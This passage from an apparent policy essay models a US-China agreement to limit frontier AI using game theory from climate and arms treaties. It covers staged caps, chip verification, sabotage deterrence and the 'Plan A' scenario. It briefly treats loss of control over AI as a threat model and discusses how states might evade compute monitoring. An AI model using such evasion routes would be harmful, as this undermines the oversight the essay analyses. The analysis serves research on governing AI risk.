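Defences against AI attacks are harder to classify. If they raised the value of mutual racing from 1 to 1.5, the critical discount factor would rise from 0.5 to 0.57, making restraint harder to sustain, as the result on adaptation suggests. But defences would also reduce the harm to a government that held back alone, and they might stop a breach from being decisive. The climate model includes neither effect, so its conclusion that governments should spend less on protection probably does not apply to AI.

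Harstad and colleagues also find that the countries least worried about the climate should make the largest investments, because they are the most tempted to cheat. By that logic, the government that feared AI less would have to do more to prove it meant to comply, though few negotiators would expect it to agree.

### When everyone knows where the danger starts

So far, each extra unit of pollution has done a little more harm. But some climate scientists fear a threshold beyond which the damage would be sudden and catastrophic. Economists have tested in the laboratory how such a threshold changes people's behaviour.

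In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave money to groups of six people. If a group did not pay enough into a common fund to reach a target, its members risked losing what they had kept. Every group failed when the risk was 10%, and half succeeded when it was 90%.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, tested groups of ten players. Cooperation was almost certain when the players knew how much they had to contribute to avoid a catastrophe, even if they were unsure how bad it would be. Cooperation collapsed when they were unsure how much they had to contribute.

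An example with two governments shows why. Suppose a government gains 1 point from each further step it takes in AI capability, and its rival loses half a point. At some level of capability, a system escapes control and both governments lose 10 points. They know only that this level is equally likely to be at any of the next several steps. The table shows each government's average gain from crossing the whole uncertain range instead of stopping before it.

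| Steps in the uncertain range | Gain from crossing alone | Gain to each if both cross |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the level is known) | −9 | −9.5 |
| 5 | −5 | −7.5 |
| 15 | 5 | −2.5 |
| 25 | 15 | 2.5 |

When the range has fewer than ten steps, a government that expects its rival to stop is better off stopping too, even without a threat of punishment. Between ten and 20 steps, the prisoner's dilemma returns because each step adds so little to the danger that a government gains by crossing alone. Both lose, however, if both cross. Beyond 20 steps, both would rather race than stop.

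Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted such a dividing line and found it in the laboratory. Groups behaved very differently on either side of it. A small improvement in knowledge could therefore make a large difference if uncertainty is close to the line, but almost none if it is far away.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a treaty on superintelligence would rarely need enforcement if the race is a trust dilemma. In a trust dilemma, as in the first two rows, each government would stop if it were confident enough that the other would too.

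Experts disagree about which level of AI capability would be dangerous, and even about how to measure it, so Washington and Beijing would have to guess. Unlike the two governments in the example, they would not know the odds, and other experiments suggest that groups cope worst with this kind of uncertainty.

Negotiators can agree on a number anyway. Barrett and Dannenberg (2013) point out that climate negotiators first did so in the 2009 Copenhagen Accord, which set a limit of 2 degrees Celsius of warming. A year later, in Cancún, they were considering 1.5 degrees, and the Paris Agreement mentions both. A compute limit chosen the same way would give inspectors something to check, but it would not make a government stop unless that government believed disaster lay just beyond it.

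### No country wins the climate by polluting first

Group size is the main factor in the environmental models, but it matters much less when two countries lead in AI. In Barrett's model, two players can always make their punishments credible, and neither can free-ride on a large group. But Harstad and colleagues find that compliance is harder with fewer members, because each loses less when cooperation ends. If a third country approached the frontier, Washington and Beijing would also have to consider whether it would rather join the limit or benefit from it without joining.

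The larger difference is what a cheater can win. A country that breaks a climate treaty saves money until the others respond, but it still lives in the same climate as they do and cannot use the savings to stop them from responding. In the earlier formula, q, the chance that a breach brings a decisive advantage, is therefore zero in the environmental models. The first defector's chance of winning is central in Aarne and Petrie's test of stability, but it has no counterpart in a treaty on carbon dioxide.

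The lessons about forgiveness and investment therefore apply best where a breach would bring only a temporary lead.

### An agreement to pause AI

Few researchers have applied these ideas to AI in a formal model. Gan (2026) comes closest in *Agreements Have a Clock*, which cites Barrett's work on self-enforcing treaties and examines when two countries would voluntarily keep a pause on frontier AI.

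In his main example, the follower is six months behind the leader, and both pay for monitoring. A country gets 3.2 points if it breaks out and its rival doesn't respond in time, 2.5 from a mutual pause, 1 from a race and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. If monitors discover a breakout in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both race again. A 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to deter cheating. But each country will pay at most 1.5 points for monitoring, because that is what it gains from a pause over a race.

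Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a follower cheats, the faster it would catch up. Catching up would take 12 months if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. As the leader's time to respond shrinks, monitoring has to become more intensive, until it costs more than the pause is worth. The table shows how long the pause can last under different assumptions.

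| Case | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

Gan stresses that the payoffs are assumptions, so the dates are illustrations, not forecasts. The game covers a single round of decisions, and mutual racing is always another possible outcome. He also counts only the financial cost of monitoring, not what a country might reveal by letting inspectors in.

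Gan's model also has a problem of credible punishment, in a form that Barrett's two-player game leaves out. In the scenario Gan uses to calibrate the physical side of the model, a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart after a breakout, so its threat to restart deters nobody, however good the monitoring is. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly and the threat more believable. At the original monitoring cost, the pause can hold only from about the sixth month to the tenth.

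## Dividing an agreement into small stages

The two countries in Gan's model either pause completely or race. Governments could instead exchange restraint a little at a time, so neither risks much by going first. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), illustrates the idea with two people who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did too. If one pays first, the other is tempted to keep the money, so neither pays. If they take turns giving small amounts, a cheat saves only one small contribution and ends the exchange, and neither person risks more than that amount.

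The idea is easy to apply to the payoffs used here. A breach normally gains 2 points once and loses 2 in every later period. Suppose that a government could exploit only a tenth of the agreement before its rival noticed and responded. It would gain 0.2. If the rival still answered by abandoning the whole agreement, the loss would stay at 2 per period, and the critical discount factor would be

δ* = 0.2 / (0.2 + 2) ≈ 0.09.

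In an earlier example, a government with a yearly discount factor of 0.48 narrowly broke a limit when its rival took a year to respond. With only a tenth of the agreement exposed, the same government would keep the limit even if its rival took three years to respond.

This result holds only if the cheater cannot break the rest of the agreement at the same time and the victim can withdraw from all of it. These conditions are not always both met. Suppose a cap on computing power covers ten data centres. If Beijing could switch all ten to forbidden work on the same night, it would gain 2 points and δ* would be 1/2 again, however slowly the governments had phased in the cap. Permanent inspectors at each site could prevent that by alerting Washington to the first violation before the others were under way.

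### Steps that cannot be undone

The second condition fails when a government cannot take back what it has given. *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) studies two players who can raise their level of cooperation or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. The paper gives disarmament as an example, since complex weapons are hard to rebuild. Irreversibility protects the cooperation already reached, but it also limits punishment, because the victim of a breach can only refuse to go further.

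Full cooperation on the first day is impossible because a government that disarmed completely while the other did nothing would have no later step to withhold. Ten equal steps would also fail. Both governments would skip the tenth because nothing follows it, which would remove their reason to take the ninth, and so on back to the first. The steps have to continue indefinitely, so that the promise of future steps supports each present one, and they have to shrink so that they add up to a finite total.

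How fast the governments can go depends on how patient they are. Suppose that the extra gain from skipping a step equals the gain from both taking it, as with the payoffs used here, and that both gains are proportional to the step's size. In the fastest schedule that holds, each step is then 1/(2δ) times as large as the one before.

| δ | Size of the first step | Completed after five steps |
|---|---|---|
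| 0.6 | 17% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 29% | 81% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 95% |

If δ is 1/2 or less, no schedule works. Dividing an irreversible exchange into stages can make it possible, but the governments need as much patience as they would for an ordinary limit they could reverse.

When the benefits of cooperation level off gradually, Lockwood and Thomas find that the players never reach the best level, however patient they are. In one of their examples, with a discount factor of 0.8, cooperation starts at 40% of that level and rises towards 80%. Close to the best level, another joint step brings the players almost nothing, but a player still gains noticeably by skipping its part. At 80%, each player already gets 96% of the possible benefit, so the shortfall matters less than it sounds. Pitchford and Snyder (2004) find a similar pattern between buyers and sellers who face the hold-up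 problem, where investment also has to come in gradually shrinking instalments.

Most steps towards a limit on AI would be easy to reverse, because a government can switch its chips back on. Destroying chips and disclosing information are exceptions. If Washington told Beijing where the largest American clusters were, it could not take that information back.

### Starting small to learn about a rival

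Small stages can also help each government learn what kind of partner it has. Watson's *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999) models two partners who are unsure of each other's intentions. They decide together how much to put at stake, starting low, then separately choose whether to cooperate or betray. His companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, finds that trustworthy partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are about each other at first.

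Suppose Washington has a discount factor of 0.8 and is unsure whether Beijing is reliable or impatient. A reliable Beijing will play grim trigger, while an impatient one, with a discount factor of 0.4, would break any full-size limit. If the limit starts at full size, Washington should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 14% chance that Beijing is reliable. If the limit starts at a tenth of full size, with every gain and loss a tenth as large, a 4% chance is enough.

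An impatient Beijing might behave well in the small first stage in order to cheat in a larger one. In this example, it has no reason to wait if the stakes grow by no more than 25% per stage. At that pace, the limit reaches full size after 11 further stages, which would take 11 years with a one-year response lag. A faster response would shorten the process and also make some impatient rivals reliable, since a government that values next year at 0.4 times this year values next month at 0.93 times this month.

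In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) used a two-round game like the one in Andreoni and Samuelson's experiment, described earlier, but let the players propose how to divide the stake between the rounds. Players moved towards putting roughly a third of the total in the first round, the division that earned pairs the most. Pairs earned more from this division when the players had chosen it than when a computer had. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that proposing a small start may signal an intention to cooperate, but they leave the explanation open.

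The first round of a staged agreement should not be too small. If almost nothing is at stake, people who plan to cheat in the second round lose little by cooperating in the first, so their cooperation is no evidence of their intentions. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing may have this weakness. Each government gives up almost nothing by keeping it open, whether or not it would ever accept a limit on AI development.

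In Watson's model, partners raise the stakes over time, but when steps can't be reversed, they have to get smaller. Which pattern suits an agreement depends on whether the main problem is doubt about the other side or the difficulty of taking back a concession.

### How arms agreements scheduled their cuts

Arms agreements have often divided their cuts into stages.

| Agreement | Schedule | Result |
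|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, in force from June 1988 | Intermediate-range missiles with no more than 200 warheads on each side after 29 months, and none after three years | Both sides finished on time |
| START I, in force from December 1994 | No more than 9,150 long-range warheads each after three years, 7,950 after five and 6,000 after seven | Both sides finished on time |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, in force from April 1997 | Destruction of 1% of the most dangerous stocks after three years, 20% after five, 45% after seven and 100% after ten | Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023 |
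| Interim deal with Iran, in force from January 2014 | Six months of nuclear limits in exchange for $4.2 billion of frozen money, in eight instalments | Both sides kept it and extended it until the full deal |

The START I treaty limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, and Russia took over the Soviet Union's obligations. The table gives the warhead totals under the treaty's counting rules.

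The later cuts were larger, contrary to the prediction for irreversible steps. START I left 43% of the American cut to the final stage, measured from the 10,563 warheads that the United States declared in 1990. The Chemical Weapons Convention left 55% of the destruction to its last three years. Starting small gave each side time to see whether the other was complying, which fits Watson's theory. A more ordinary explanation for the chemical schedule is that governments had to build destruction plants before they could destroy much. Washington and Moscow also expected to negotiate further arms agreements, so the last stage of one treaty was not the end of their dealings.

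Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union first declared the number and location of their missiles, and inspectors checked the declarations within about three months of the treaty's entry into force. The two countries then destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, which completed the treaty's final stage. If either side had cheated, though, the other would still have had nuclear weapons that could reach the same targets.

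The destruction of chemical weapons fell far behind schedule. Russia reached the 1% target in 2003, three years late. The other members extended the deadlines, but both Russia and the United States still missed the last date the convention allowed, in April 2012. Lack of money and technical difficulties explain most of the delay, and neither country responded by giving up destruction. A staged agreement can thus survive honest delays, but repeatedly extending deadlines makes it harder to tell delay from cheating.

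The interim deal with Iran came closest to the small exchanges Schelling described. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5% and gradually diluted or converted the stock it had already enriched beyond that level. Two of the eight payments to Iran depended on inspectors confirming that the dilution was on schedule. If either side had stopped, the other would have lost at most a few weeks' worth of concessions.

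The full Iran nuclear deal, agreed in July 2015, put more of the exchange at the beginning. Before its sanctions relief began in January 2016, Iran had removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and sent about 98% of its enriched uranium abroad. Washington could reimpose sanctions with a signature, but Iran needed years to rebuild what it had given up. After Trump left the deal, Iran responded slowly, announcing five departures from the limits between May 2019 and January 2020, about 60 days apart. The concessions in a staged agreement should therefore be about equally hard to reverse, or one side will find leaving much easier than the other.

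Trade agreements offer a more encouraging comparison. Mercosur, a bloc that Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay founded in 1991, planned to cut tariffs between its members by 61% by June 1992 and eliminate them by the end of 1994. Such deals can deepen because firms specialise and build factories to serve a partner's market (Chisik 1998). The firms would then lose more if the agreement collapsed, so governments can keep to lower tariffs than they could at the start. A cap on AI doesn't create this dependence by itself, so it would need to come with something both countries would miss, such as joint safety research or shared access to markets.

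### What the stages of an AI agreement could be

The INF sequence of declarations, inspections and cuts suggests a similar order for AI. The table sets out one hypothetical version.

| Stage | What each government would do | How the other could check |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Tell the other about serious AI accidents within days | Compare reports with damage seen abroad |
| Declared compute | List its large data centres and their number of chips | Use satellites and intelligence on chip sales and power use |
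| Inspected cap | Keep training runs below a loose limit | Place inspectors at declared sites |
| Tighter cap | Lower the limit at intervals | Continue inspections and search for undeclared sites |

The early stages put little at risk and give each side practice. Schelling recommends small stages for large negotiations, where rivals can use minor bargains to show that they understand the value of trust. He adds that rivals who hope for a major settlement should keep some minor issues open, because they may be unable to start negotiating if only the ultimate issue remains.

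Paul Triolo's suggestion, described earlier, would divide the first stage into domestic reporting rules and then a shared threshold. For the second stage, officials could use the measure of chip power already in Washington's November rule as the unit. A shared register could apply it to both countries.

The stages also need obligations that outsiders can see. Schelling notes that when a government cannot observe what it cares about, a bargain has to rest on something it can observe, and that a threat can apply to preparations that do no harm by themselves. For AI, such preparations could include large chip orders and new power connections. A government that objected to an unexplained power station would react a year or more before the data centre using its power could train a forbidden model.

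*A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI released in 2024, is one of the few published plans with explicit phases. In the first phase, countries adopt measures to prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years. The second is for building international institutions to keep those measures from collapsing, and the third is for developing powerful AI under human control. The largest commitment comes first, which is the opposite of starting small. The plan's supporters would reply that small steps are pointless if superintelligence could arrive before governments had finished them.

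Washington could also follow the example of the interim deal with Iran and reward China for each completed stage with a small amount of advanced computing power. Renting it out would work better than selling chips, because American suppliers could cut off a rented service the day after a breach, while China would keep any chips it had bought. A Chinese company might still use the rented service for forbidden work, so the suppliers would have to monitor its use.

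### Where small stages stop helping

The calculation that gave a δ* of 0.09 assumed that a government would abandon the whole agreement over the breach of a tenth of it. That threat may not be credible, because the victim would also lose the other nine-tenths. The victim would probably prefer a proportional response, such as exceeding the cap by the same amount as the cheater. But then the cheater gains 0.2 once and loses only 0.2 per period, and δ* is 1/2 again. The smaller the stages, the harder it is to make a credible threat of a response much larger than the offence.

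Small stages also make it easier to break an agreement gradually. Schelling warns that if a government threatens to retaliate only against a major violation, its rival can commit that violation in steps too small to trigger the response. The government can make its threat credible again by dividing the punishment too and imposing the first small penalties, so that the rival expects the later ones. But restraint still requires at least as much patience as it would under an undivided agreement.

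As the limit on computing power tightens, each side also becomes more vulnerable to what the other has hidden. Suppose Beijing keeps a secret stock of chips worth 10 units of computing power. The stock gives Beijing a 10% advantage if both governments may openly use 100 units, a 50% advantage if the limit is 20 units, and a 100% advantage if it is 10. Inspections that were good enough for the first stages may therefore be too weak for the last ones, and a government that foresees this may refuse to start.

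A decisive advantage is the most serious obstacle, because the governments may be unable to divide it. If crossing some level of capability would settle the contest, a state would gain nearly as much by cheating at the stage that contains that level as by cheating on the whole agreement. The table uses the earlier example, in which a breach might win a lasting prize worth 11 per period, and shows the critical discount factor if a breach can exploit all of the ordinary gain and if it can exploit only a tenth.

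| Chance that a breach wins (q) | Whole gain exposed | A tenth exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | none | none |

Staging makes restraint much easier when q is small, but it leaves the ceiling on q at one in five. It would raise the ceiling only if a smaller breach also had a smaller chance of winning, which might be true of a slightly oversized training run but probably not of a secret project to automate AI research. A government planning such a project would also have every reason to comply fully with the early stages, so its rival could learn little from its good record.

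The last problem is that AI advances quickly relative to the schedules of past agreements. At the rate METR estimates, START I's seven-year schedule would span almost 20 doublings of AI's time horizon, and the INF Treaty's three years would span more than eight. Even the interim deal with Iran would span more than one. With stages as long as START I's, the cap for the final stage would apply to systems unlike any the negotiators knew when they signed. Stages lasting a few weeks would keep up better, but inspectors would have to confirm each step within days. Russia took six years to destroy the first 1% of its chemical weapons, even though they were in storage where inspectors could count them.

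## What could lengthen the horizon

Inspectors who could confirm each stage within days would also shorten the response lag. Governments can change the other terms in the conditions for restraint by lowering the chance q that a breach brings a decisive advantage, reducing the value w of that advantage, and raising the value R of restraint. A limit may also delay powerful AI, which gives both sides more future to lose if restraint breaks down.

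### Catching a breach sooner

Suppose again that a government values next year at 0.48 of this year. Its rival would need eight months to discover a breach, one to confirm it and three to respond. Inspections that cut discovery to one month would reduce the lag from twelve months to five and raise δ from 0.48 to 0.74. Instant discovery would raise it only to 0.78, because confirming the breach and responding would still take four months. Raising δ further would require faster decisions.

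Frequent inspections can work even if each one is unreliable. If each has a chance d of exposing a breach, and the rival then races, the critical discount factor with the usual payoffs is 1 / (1 + d). The same government would break a limit if a yearly inspection were certain to expose the breach, but keep it if monthly inspections each had only a 7% chance of doing so. This assumes that every inspection is a fresh chance to find the breach, which is false if the breach is at a secret site that inspectors never visit.

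In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide verification into watching declared sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They think the first two tasks are technically feasible now. Inspectors can cut the power to a declared site as a last resort, and nearly all advanced chips pass through a few companies, such as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Finding hidden chips is harder, and gets harder as developers need fewer chips to build a dangerous system.

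Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. The other 22% have no confirmed owner, though Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of them to China. A treaty body with access to manufacturers' sales records could probably trace more.

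### The state of verification

The oldest verification methods are the most developed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes on-site inspection as established but invasive. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the least mature.

| Method | State in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
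| On-site inspection | Established, but invasive | *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* |
| Video inspection of data centres | Relatively established | *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* |
| Audits of the capacity that cloud companies give their customers | New | *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* |
| Software that recognises AI training from power and network data | 95% accurate when the operator cooperates; nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate evasion | Ansari |
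| Meters built into chips | No working prototype | Ansari |

Ansari cites an estimate that chip meters would need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread widely. If work started now, they would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The earlier date is almost four years after Metaculus's median forecast for the arrival of "weakly general AI".

Both governments would also have to trust the meters. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each device could contain two security processors, one from each side, and lock itself if their outputs differed. Inspectors could also take apart one finished device in every thousand. If a manufacturer had tampered with 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of them, and with 3,000 the chance would be 95%. Sampling therefore works better against a large secret training run, which would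 need many compromised devices, than against the theft of a model, which might need only one.

On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026). Amodo, an engineering company that works on such tools, was then building a pilot system on a single rack of Nvidia chips to check declared work by recomputing it. Another company, Lucid Computing, was running a test site where a government-funded team tried to defeat the safeguards and published its findings, including the failures.

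These trials concern declared chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, explicitly excludes undeclared computing power. Better monitoring of known sites would shorten the response lag there but make hidden sites more attractive to a cheater.

Governments could fund more of this work before they agree on any limit. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that government and industry form a consortium to build and deploy prototypes. Harack (2025) argues in *Verification for International AI Governance* that research now would reduce the cost of verification and the security worries it raises, widening the range of agreements that states could reach later. Enforcing Washington's November chip rule could also provide practice, but Beijing may distrust tools that the United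 States first developed to hold China back.

### Keeping a breach far from the prize

A low cap can reduce q by forcing a cheater to hide for a long time before winning anything. Suppose a secret project has a 30% chance of being discovered each year, discovery stops it in time, and it succeeds if it stays hidden long enough. The table shows the discount factor that restraint would then require if the prize were worth 11 per period.

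| Years of hidden work needed | Chance of staying hidden (q) | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | none |
| 5 | 17% | 0.86 |
| 10 | 3% | 0.54 |

The calculation overstates the temptation because it treats the prize as if it arrived at once. Even so, the distance between permitted systems and decisive ones matters a great deal. As algorithms improve, a cap that leaves ten years of work between the two today might leave five a few years later unless the governments tighten it.

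Governments can also protect the nuclear forces that would limit what a winner could take. Patell and Guest point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes arranged its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a war. Washington and Beijing could similarly agree not to use AI to hunt for each other's missile submarines. Such a promise would be hard to verify, and Harack expects detailed rules on AI in weapons to face severe political obstacles.

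### Threatening sabotage

A government that could sabotage a cheater's project before it succeeded could also threaten to do so. Safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, named this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which each side could destroy the other. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage and that states already have the means to threaten them, such as cyberattacks. They say they are describing a balance that may soon exist, not calling for attacks, and they suggest ways to keep that balance stable.

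*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a ladder of sabotage that starts with cyberattacks and the corruption of a rival's models and ends with the destruction of data centres or chip factories. The threat of sabotage alone might persuade governments to avoid provocative projects. The balance is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects. Deterrence by sabotage therefore requires much of the same information as a limit verified by inspections.

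In the formula, a credible threat of this kind lowers q. If q falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the prize is 11, the critical discount factor falls from 1 to 0.67. But the threat can also shorten the horizon, because a malfunction that looks like an attack could end the relationship. Suppose the yearly chance of the relationship lasting falls from 80% to 65% as a result. With a one-year lag and a 3% discount for impatience, δ falls from 0.78 to 0.63, which is below 0.67, so the limit still fails. If the chance falls only to 75%, δ is 0.73 and the limit holds.

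Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that MAIM deters only leaders who already believe in it, and an important official may not be aware of it. They expect it to be temporary, since better chips and algorithms would keep changing what a project needs. They also argue that a government trying to stay competitive under MAIM would want AI systems that strongly favoured its own side, which might make those systems more likely to behave dangerously. They concede that an unrestrained race also raises the risk of escalation.

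A government that fears sabotage also has reason to hide or bury its data centres, much as Robert Johnson expected China to rebuild its nuclear sites underground after an attack. Doing so would lengthen the response lag and weaken the threat of sabotage. Sabotage therefore works better as a supplement to inspections than as a substitute for them.

### Making restraint worth more

A leader could raise the value of restraint for its rival by sharing some of its technology. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), models such a bargain. The follower agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology for civilian purposes and inspects them to check that they aren't diverting it to weapons.

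The draft paper *IAEA Solution* (2022) finds that, in its model, the bargain can be self-enforcing. It can hold even when neither side can verify that the other is complying, and sometimes when simply paying the follower to hold back would fail. When the rewards of being ahead are high, though, the gap between leader and follower must be neither too small nor too large. A likely reason is that a close follower has too good a chance of winning, while a distant one poses too little threat for the leader to share.

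Suppose the leader shares knowledge that raises the follower's payoff by 0.5 points per period and lowers the leader's by 0.2. The follower's critical discount factor falls from 0.5 to 0.38. With a prize of 11, the highest q at which it might keep the limit rises from 20% to 25%. The leader's critical discount factor rises to 0.55, and its highest q falls to 18%. Sharing therefore helps most when the follower is the one tempted to cheat.

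In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish between sharing resources, access and profits. Access, such as rented computing power, is the easiest to withdraw after a breach, but the November chip rule restricts it.

A government might also be less afraid of losing if the winner could guarantee its survival and independence. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's existence. It could require its AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty, or change who may authorise their use in war. Such promises run into the commitment problem described earlier, because a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that has just become vastly more powerful. Its leaders or their aims may also change.

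If a guarantee reduced the winner's payoff from 11 to 6 and raised the loser's from −9 to −4, the highest q at which a trusting government could keep the limit would double from 20% to 40%. For a government that thinks its rival is as likely to race as to reciprocate, it would double from 10% to 20%. Patell and Guest think a complete guarantee would be very hard to make credible if everyone were sure that the United States was about to dominate. They are more hopeful about cases where its rivals doubt this, because partial reassurance might then be enough to prevent a war.

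### How a limit lengthens its own horizon

An earlier example showed that a cap is worth more to both sides if it delays powerful AI. Such a cap can therefore hold even when the governments are less sure of each other. Suppose again that the median time to powerful AI is one year if either government races, and that its arrival is worth nothing to either side. With a one-year lag and a 3% discount for impatience, the table shows how confident a government must be that its rival will play grim trigger, rather than race at once, before it should hold back.

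| Median arrival if both keep the cap | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 1 year (no delay) | No confidence is enough |
| 18 months | 36% |
| 2 years | 22% |
| 3 years | 12% |
| 10 years | 4% |

Expectations about the cap can therefore be self-fulfilling. If both governments expect it to hold, they also expect a long future, so they keep it and AI arrives slowly. If both expect it to collapse, they race, and AI arrives too soon for a long future to influence their choices. Racing remains an equilibrium in every row. A cap that barely slows AI requires far more trust than a strict one, which counts against starting with a token limit and leaving it there.

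The slow outcome is harder to reach if a breach could be decisive. Suppose a government that raced alone had a one-in-ten chance of a lasting advantage, worth 11 per period to the winner and −9 to the loser. The confidence needed in the three-year row would then rise from 12% to 24%.

A delay would give engineers time to build better verification tools, which would strengthen the cap. By the estimate Ansari cites, chip meters would come into wide use after a three-year delay had ended but well within a ten-year one.

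### Plan A

The most detailed plan for reaching the slow outcome is a scenario that the AI Futures Project released on 9 July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The project's announcement, *AI 2040*, presents "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to the project, explains the agreement. In the late 2020s, an American president proposes joint regulation of AI. China accepts because it shares the fear of losing control and because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one or two years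 to get ready.

The two countries then raise a ceiling on AI capabilities together. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts, and use them to work on making more advanced AI safe. Around 2040, once they are confident of success, they give trustworthy AI systems control over matters such as nuclear weapons, while people continue to make ordinary policy.

Alexander gives three reasons not to go more slowly. Agreements break down over time, as the nuclear deals with Russia and Iran did. A secret project could eventually catch up. Chips and algorithms could improve until a dangerous system needed so little computing power that nobody could verify a ban. A delay therefore lengthens the horizon only temporarily.

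The planned end in 2040 could become a last round, which would tempt both sides to cheat in the 2030s. The scenario avoids this by ending with an arrangement that both governments trust, so that neither gains by racing just before it. That depends on researchers solving the safety problem on time and in a way that convinces both governments.

Alexander estimates that the two governments could track 98.5% of existing chips. The project estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving Washington clear evidence, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A*. Alexander says a hidden effort of that size would need more than a decade to win. Much tracing remains to be done, since 22% of chips currently have no confirmed owner.

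A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes a passage from the scenario that puts a covert project's chance of victory below 10% and concludes that it would not be worth attempting. With the payoffs used here, that conclusion depends on the size of the prize. At a 10% chance, a government with a discount factor of 0.67 keeps the limit if the prize is 11, but it needs a discount factor of 1, or perfect patience, if the prize is 21. The reader adds that China might run a secret project anyway, because the agreement would slow America whether or not the project succeeded.

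The project's own list of open questions includes a different worry, from the researcher Tom Davidson. While the ceiling holds, both countries build up huge numbers of chips that they may not use for advancing AI. If the agreement collapsed, they could switch those chips to a race at once. He calls this "dry tinder". The gain from a breach would grow every year, as in the example where the temptation eventually outgrew the benefit of restraint. The governments could cap chips instead, but progress would then depend more on algorithms, which leak to secret projects more easily than chips do.

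### Why a leader would agree

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the blogger Dave Friedman argues that verification cannot give either state a reason to keep accepting the deal as power and leaders change. He also argues that the two sides would still need trust, because they would rely on initial declarations, inspectors and dispute-settlement bodies. According to Friedman, the project's own assessment says that much of the core verification work has not started or is not on track. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan explains how to make computing power visible but not how the two governments would make joint decisions. Each increase in the ceiling could then restart bargaining over terms.

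The United States has the most to give up. Suppose the agreement is worth only 2.5 points per period to Washington because it ends the American lead, and that Washington thinks a breach would have a 25% chance of winning a prize of 11. Washington would then average 3.5 points in each period after a breach, more than the agreement gives it, so no amount of patience would make it keep the limit. It might keep the limit if a breach endangered every country. If a breach lowered every country's payoff by 2 points in that period and every later one, whoever won, the critical discount factor would be 0.33. With a 1-point loss, even perfect patience would barely be enough.

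Plan A therefore depends on an American government that already fears AI more than it values the lead. A member of the project wrote in reply to a reader that governments would probably be more willing to act later, once AI had larger effects on the world. But the member also warned that secret projects would be much more worrying if the agreement began after AI had started to speed up its own development.
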